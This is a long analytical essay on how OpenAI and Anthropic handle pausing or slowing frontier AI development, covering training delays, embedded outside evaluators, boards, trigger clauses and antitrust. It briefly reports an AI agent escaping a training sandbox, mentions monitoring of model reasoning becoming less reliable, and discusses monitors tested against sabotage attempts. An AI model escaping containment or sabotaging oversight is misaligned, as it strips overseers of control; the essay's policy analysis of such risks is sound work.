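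Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. They did suggest that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That limit may be close, because OpenAI's main monitoring method is to read the reasoning that models write out as they work, and Pachocki wrote in September that the company was becoming progressively less able to rely on it.

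The founders' old fear of an "AGI dictatorship" is still visible in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, where Altman and Brockman credit commercial competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power and call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". But they also argue that competition makes shared rules necessary, since a cautious lab could otherwise fall behind. According to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026), Altman had told The New York Times in November that he and Brockman differ on the risks and safeguards. That disagreement may help explain why their proposal leaves so much open.

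Pachocki is the most explicit about staying at the frontier. He recalls that OpenAI sought far more computing power after 2017 because its researchers thought this was the only way to be at the frontier and influence AGI. He now gives the same reason for directing OpenAI's research towards recursive self-improvement. But he stresses that he does not think greatly accelerating this research is right for the field as a whole.

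OpenAI's founders decided in 2015 to build advanced AI because they believed others would build it anyway. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, gives much the same reason for its current work on AI that improves itself, though he would prefer everyone to be more careful. OpenAI therefore still relies on its founders' argument, and now applies it to a technology that its leaders consider more dangerous.

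### What the companies did alone

OpenAI slowed some of its work before its leaders called on others to do so. It disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring systems add roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models they monitor.

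On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model, Astra, and would slow development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's safety framework required this. OpenAI released Astra 27 days later. In late September it paused training of its latest models again, as The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) reported. The pause followed an agent's escape from a sandbox, a sealed-off training environment. Altman and Brockman later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

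Research sped up despite these pauses. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in mid-August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI was also short of computing power, and in September it stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A company that cannot serve all its customers may find it easier to postpone a training run.

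Anthropic acted later, without an incident of its own to force the decision. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the nearest rival were three months behind, a six-week delay would halve Anthropic's lead.

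The delay is much shorter than the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. A developer would need about nine six-week delays, or 26 waits of 14 days, to reach one year.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Wants slower progress and legal speed limits | Wants limits on superintelligence relative to people |
| What stayed | Build at the frontier; no halt; authoritarian states must not lead | Build smarter AI; stay at the frontier; prevent a concentration of power |
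| What it did alone | Outside evaluators; six-week delay; 14-day wait | Training pauses; largest run on hold in August; more monitoring |
| What depends on others | Common limits among democracies' developers; talks with authoritarian states | Shared thresholds, standards and checks |

Each company accepted delays of weeks on its own but made any step that might lose it the lead conditional on a joint agreement. Competition explains this pattern well, but it explains less well why Anthropic delayed training at all while its rivals continued. The six-week delay is therefore modest evidence that belief still affects decisions that sacrifice a competitive advantage. The evidence would be stronger if the delay had served only safety, but a company about to spend heavily on a model also has a commercial reason to protect it from theft.

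In February, Anthropic dropped a promise that would have required it to stop if its safeguards fell behind. The delay it announced nine months later was voluntary, as was its offer to extend the delay if necessary. Its leaders have shown that they will sometimes slow down, but they have kept the right to decide when.

Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's prospectus centred on a plan to use AI to build better AI. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would restrict that plan. Amodei asked for such a limit less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading, which suggests that he means it. But he wants a law that would also bind his rivals, so Anthropic could slow down without falling behind them.

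### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Neither Google DeepMind nor Meta seems to have answered Amodei's plan as a company. But some of their senior staff had signed the July statement, including Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist. Zhao wrote that AI was advancing at a rate "that our society might not be ready for". Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher, named Demis Hassabis among the AI leaders who had publicly supported being able to slow down. Hassabis's view counts for less now that he no longer runs Google DeepMind day to day.

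*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's proposal. His response is weak evidence of what xAI will do, because he also called for a pause in 2023 while he was starting the company. His majority of the votes at SpaceX would let him order a slowdown immediately.

### The sceptics and the developers' reply

Karpf accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting one of the competitors set the terms. When Amodei called for pacing, Anthropic was in the lead, preparing to sell shares and boasting of a $30 trillion market. The leading company has the most to gain if everyone slows down together. Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way to do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That may be the only kind of pacing companies would accept, but it also means they give up little by supporting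 it.

Others doubt that the companies want to slow down at all. After Anthropic's June proposal, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The later training delay is evidence against the strongest version of that charge. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future*, called the essay's principles a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The criticism is fair for now, because a limit that can loosen and has no starting point doesn't restrict anyone yet.

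Lobbying may be a better guide than essays to whether a company's beliefs have changed. In September, Altman backed independent auditors and shared standards, according to Kanchwala in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. That month Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits, including one in Massachusetts. A company can consistently want national standards and oppose a badly written state bill. But if OpenAI supports audits mainly where no legislature is about to require them, its support is weak evidence that its beliefs have changed.

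Mowshowitz gives Anthropic more credit. He thinks it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. He supports much of Amodei's plan for legislation, but objects to Amodei's continued belief that a careful company does more good than harm by staying in the race.

Some employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety and had lost touch with how severe the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to its training delay. It added that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. That is a good answer to people who want to restrict only releases, but it raises the harder question of whether the powerful models both companies already use internally are safe.

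### "The Chinese won't pause"

The developers need the US government to carry out most of their plans. Amodei notes that some useful coordination between companies is legally difficult, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause. According to Axios, he said, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," and added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters".

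Bessent makes the same argument as the founders, but about countries instead of companies. Amodei accepts much of it, which is why he opposes a halt and wants to keep controls on exports to China. But he thinks the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. The two men disagree mainly about how large the lead is and how much of it to give up for safety. Bessent was also talking about a pause, whereas Amodei was proposing slower progress.

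The Trump administration has since moved somewhat closer to the developers' position. By Amodei's account, it has agreed with China on a channel for reporting AI incidents, and a White House accord on superintelligence supports placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Neither measure slows AI development. Whether China would accept a slower pace is hard to know without offering it terms that both sides could verify, and the July signatories warned that the tools for verification did not exist.

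## Which arrangements help a developer change course in time?

Intel's leaders gave up the business the company was founded for. Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore founded Intel in 1968 to make memory chips, and its managers still thought of it as a memory company in the early 1980s, when Japanese producers were selling better chips for less. Intel's share of the market for its main type of memory chip fell from more than 80% in 1974 to a few per cent in 1984. In 1985 Moore, then chief executive, and his deputy Andy Grove decided to leave that market. Grove later recalled asking Moore what a new chief executive would do if the board threw them out. Moore said the newcomer would get out of memories, so Grove suggested doing it themselves.

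Robert Burgelman found in *Fading Memories* (1994) that most of Intel's shift from memory chips to processors had happened before Moore and Grove decided on it. Intel had too little factory capacity for all its products, so its planners gave priority to whatever earned the most per silicon wafer. If, for example, a wafer of memory chips earned $1,000 and a wafer of processors earned $4,000, a planner would give every spare wafer to processors, without having to decide what kind of company Intel was. By the time Moore and Grove decided, only one of Intel's eight factories was still making the memory chips. The research budget, which senior managers controlled more directly, changed more slowly, and about a third of it was still going to memory.

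Intel's planners could see the evidence in their regular figures and had permission to act on it. Intel could also afford the change because processors were already making money. A company that lacks any one of these advantages is likely to change late. Polaroid's engineers, for example, had a digital camera but no authority to sell it.

Intel's rule would not help an AI developer whose strategy made the world less safe. The rule moved resources to whatever earned more, which for a developer is usually a more capable model. Profit figures don't include evidence of danger, so someone has to look for it.

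### Seeing the evidence

Internal auditors check whether a company's controls work, and they report to the board instead of to the managers they are checking. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes three things these auditors could examine at an AI developer: the models themselves, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring), or the way the company makes decisions. Audits of models give the most direct evidence of danger, but they are expensive and soon out of date. Audits of decision-making cost least and stay valid longest. They could show a board whether a safety team's warning reached the directors or an executive overrode it first.

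Internal audit is standard at banks and listed companies, but there is little evidence yet of how well it would work at an AI developer. Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of roughly 110 days between major model releases, so an annual audit would take place about once every three releases. They also repeat an earlier warning that auditors may struggle to stay independent in fast-moving, founder-led organisations. Auditors usually compare a company's conduct with its own rules, so they would notice if a developer broke its promise to pause, but might have nothing to report if the developer removed the promise first.

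Outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to place evaluators inside Anthropic with employee-like access, and Sam Altman soon made the same promise for OpenAI.

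Anthropic's first partner in embedded evaluation was the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic thinks evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

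OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Besides METR, they are Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models. The published terms show how much "embedded" can vary:

| Evaluator and developer | Size or length | What evaluators can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, since October 2026 | Internal tools, with employee-like access | Its risk assessments, though Anthropic can require redactions |
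| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems; approved staff | Two reports, with limits on using what staff say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models and selected internal tests | Results on released models only, after OpenAI has checked for confidential information |

The first row draws on EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and the second mainly on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not "employee-level". Transluce can request more access during the pilot, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused.

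Critics object most to the rules about talking to staff. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to a rule quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Talking to a worried employee is often the quickest way to learn of a problem that nobody has written down, so these rules weaken the programme where it could be most useful. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such work exist yet and that it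 expects to deepen these relationships.

The terms have still improved. In June, METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before it could publish a summary of its tests on GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the November agreement, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Transluce will also give its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which matters because the committee can halt a release.

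METR's work at Anthropic is the best evidence so far of what outside evaluators can achieve. In May, METR (2026) found that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates research. From August to October, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what the company told different readers. Its public report in August said the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

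Outsiders would probably not have learned this without METR, but they can't check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. That is a good reason under Anthropic's own theory of the race, but it would also be convenient for a company with something to hide.

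An evaluator that needs a developer's goodwill may also soften its work, even when nothing is redacted. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR's need for strong working relationships with companies affected how it designed that project. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, citing METR's small staff, its social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic's ability to withdraw whatever authority it grants.

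Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Banking provides some support for the idea. In 1983 an American regulator moved an office that supervised savings institutions from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of the staff didn't move, and the office carried out fewer examinations. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche later found that institutions in that district took more risks than similar ones elsewhere, and more of them failed. But bank supervisors have legal authority, and even they can be reluctant to challenge banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Federal Reserve asked the finance professor David Beim why its supervisors had missed so much. He described a staff that was afraid to speak up and deferred too much to the banks.

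None of these evaluators has the job of testing a founding worldview. Apollo looks for models that work against their developers, and METR has measured the pace of research, but none is assigned to study whether Anthropic or OpenAI makes the race more dangerous by taking part. A board could commission that study from someone with no stake in the answer.

### Disagreement inside the company

Employees can see things that auditors and evaluators miss, but they need to be able to report them without serious personal loss. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It stopped after journalists exposed the practice. California's SB-53 now protects some employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection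 mainly covers people whose job is to manage such risks, so an ordinary engineer who notices something alarming may be less protected. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argues that recent firings at OpenAI show the danger of relying on self-policing.

A board that hears no disagreement can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the plan. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments found that this led to better decisions than relying on an expert's unchallenged advice. Sincere dissent seems to work even better. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) had groups discuss a problem with one member who either sincerely disagreed or played the part, and the groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better ideas.

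Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2002) tested about 200 employees and managers on an investment decision. Each person chose an option alone and then joined a group of three. Groups whose members had all chosen the same option mostly looked for information that supported it. A member who had actually preferred another option reduced this bias more than an assigned devil's advocate did. The exercises were short and had nothing at stake, whereas a dissenter in a company may tire or be fired. Still, the result suggests a problem for Anthropic, which interviews candidates partly for agreement with its mission. It could ask a sceptic on its staff to argue against racing, but it may not have hired many people who believe the company should never have entered the race.

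### Giving someone the power to act

OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust resemble the charitable foundations that have long controlled large Danish companies such as Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk. In *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (2018), Steen Thomsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned companies borrow less than others, survive longer and replace their managers less often. That suits a company that needs protection from impatient investors, but it is less encouraging for one that needs to change course, because low management turnover can reflect either patience or neglect by the foundation.

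Henry Hansmann and Thomsen also found that these companies performed better where the foundation kept some distance from them, for instance by having few people on both boards. At OpenAI, by contrast, nearly all the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. But the Danish study measured financial performance, and a board that oversees AI safety may need more inside knowledge than one that oversees a brewery.

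A foundation that controls a company can act quickly. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of the drug maker's shares but has 77% of the votes. In 2025, after rivals had taken much of the market for weight-loss drugs and the share price had collapsed, the chief executive left under pressure. The foundation then disagreed with the board over how fast to replace its members, and the chairman and six other directors left too. Everyone could see the warning signs in sales and the share price. It would be much harder for a foundation to act on a disputed estimate of catastrophic risk while the company's revenue was growing.

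Directors who own no equity have no money to lose by slowing a product down. Michael Weisbach's 1988 study of large American companies gives some support for independent boards, finding that those dominated by outsiders were more likely than others to remove a chief executive after poor results. But outsiders depend on managers for information, and they may be unable to enforce a dismissal. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, but he returned within days and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

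Founder control can also expire on a fixed date. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, wants supervoting stock to lose its extra votes within seven years of a listing. For Anthropic that would mean November 2033. An expiry date is simple and hard to dispute, but it applies whether or not the founders are right. It would also shift voting power to ordinary shareholders, who may want the company to go faster. A developer worried about safety would do better to pass the expired votes to trustees.

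Planned succession would help because a new leader has less to defend. In a 1997 study that followed 132 California banks for nine years, Barry Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput found that banks whose senior managers had changed were more willing to recognise bad loans and write them off. Similarly, a new chief executive at an AI developer could admit that a safety plan had failed without admitting a personal failure. The benefit shrinks if the founder picks a loyal successor and stays on as chairman.

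Employees could elect some of the directors. A venture capitalist made a case for this in Brookings' *Researchers United?*, arguing that the few people who can build frontier models are very hard to replace and often spot risks before their leaders do. The best evidence on employee directors comes from Germany, where a 1994 reform exempted some new companies from reserving a third of their supervisory board seats for workers. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared companies founded just before and after the reform. Those with employee directors invested more and paid about the same wages. So employee directors don't seem to hurt a company, but they don't seem to slow it down either. At a developer, though, employee directors would share the staff's beliefs and financial interests.

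### Promises with a trigger

A developer can make stopping easier by saying beforehand when it will stop. Investors can then allow for a pause when they buy shares, and suppliers can write it into contracts. The commitment also gives managers less room to reinterpret bad news when a deadline is close.

Most developers' promises are too loose to help them change course in time. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The last column below gives the score of an imaginary company that copied the best practice among the twelve on every criterion.

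| Part of the framework | Median score | Score if a company copied every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Governance has the widest gap, though it should be the easiest to close, since a company needs no scientific breakthrough to appoint an auditor. Seven of the twelve companies got no marks for internal audit. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about big steps like pausing, and left unclear who had the final say. Stelling and colleagues judged what companies had written, not what they did, so a company could score well and still ignore its own framework. They also did the scoring before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.

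A better clause would name a number and a person. Here is an invented one about AI that speeds up AI research:

> Every three months, an outside evaluator will use the method in the appendix to estimate how fast the company's best models, including unreleased ones, are improving compared with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. If the result is at least 1.75 times the earlier rate, the evaluator will inform the board and publish the figure within 10 days. Within 14 days of that notice, the company will stop all training meant to produce a more capable model. It may resume once its monitors catch at least 950 of 1,000 sabotage attempts in a test that the evaluator designs. Only the independent trustees may waive these training restrictions, by a vote of at least four out of five. A waiver lasts 30 days, and the trustees will publish their reasons the same day. If the company withholds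 data the evaluator needs, the restrictions apply as if the result had been 1.75. Any change to this clause takes effect six months after the company publishes it.

Experts could reasonably choose other numbers. The threshold is below two because the measurement is uncertain and a margin leaves time to react. Brinsa reports that METR's main analysis of Anthropic found scores on a broad index of capabilities rising about 1.9 times as fast as before. The clause would therefore have stopped training this autumn, whereas a threshold of two would not. Under other reasonable assumptions, the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The clause fixes the method in advance because a company that chose it after seeing the results could nearly always find one that let it carry on.

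Suppose the developer had instead written, "If AI significantly accelerates our research, we may consider a pause, as appropriate, taking our competitors' progress into account." In October, Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while most of METR's team thought the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. An executive could call either figure significant, or neither. Even an executive who accepted that the condition had been met could hold a meeting, consider a pause, observe that a rival was close behind and continue training without breaking the promise. Amodei's conditional promise to stop has the same weakness, because only Anthropic decides what it believes.

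The precise clause could fail too. The index mostly covers tasks with clear right answers, so a danger that showed up elsewhere would not trigger the clause. The company might also train its monitors to pass the evaluator's test. Above all, a developer that stopped alone could lose its lead, which was Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause. Rule 6 would make dropping such a promise slower and more embarrassing, but it wouldn't remove the competitive pressure to do so.

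### Sharing the cost

A right to cancel computing contracts can make a pause cheaper. A developer that pays $60 billion a year for computing power would save $15 billion during a pause if it could cancel half of that power for six months. If the supplier charged $1.2 billion a year for this right, the developer would save money on average when the chance of a pause in any year was above 8%. Founders who say that a pause may be necessary but won't pay for the right to cancel probably don't expect to use it.

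Suppliers might charge far more than that to cover the risk of a pause that stopped every developer at once, which would leave the suppliers with idle data centres and no other customers of the same size.

An agreement among rivals would address the fear of falling behind, but American competition law makes it risky. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned its members from competing on price, rejecting its argument that competition itself was dangerous because it would lead to cheap, unsafe engineering. Developers that agreed to train models more slowly could face the same objection. Regulators have also seen rivals collude against the public interest. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

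Ball (2025) says in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that even sharing safety research could cause antitrust trouble, and suggests that a government or private body act as go-between. Developers can also ask the US Justice Department beforehand whether it would object to a plan. A favourable answer would reassure them, but a customer or competitor could still sue. Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, ideally narrowly, because a general licence to slow down together would also let today's leaders keep out newcomers.

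A law that binds every developer at once needs no such exemption, and it suits founders who believe the entry argument. Ball is wary of a central regulator and proposes that developers volunteer for oversight by government-licensed private bodies. In return, developers would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This might attract companies that fear being sued, but a reckless developer could stay out, and the pressure on the others would remain.

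Legislators also have to decide what to regulate. Ball would regulate companies instead of individual models, because many rules written before 2025 set thresholds that missed the new reasoning models. Amodei's proposals would go further than any of the voluntary schemes by limiting the speed of development. A national law still wouldn't bind developers in other countries, so opponents of strict limits could still point to China.

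The penalty also has to be large enough to matter. Stelling and colleagues note that under SB-53 a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as one. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million of revenue about every eight minutes. The law also gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because vague commitments are harder to violate.
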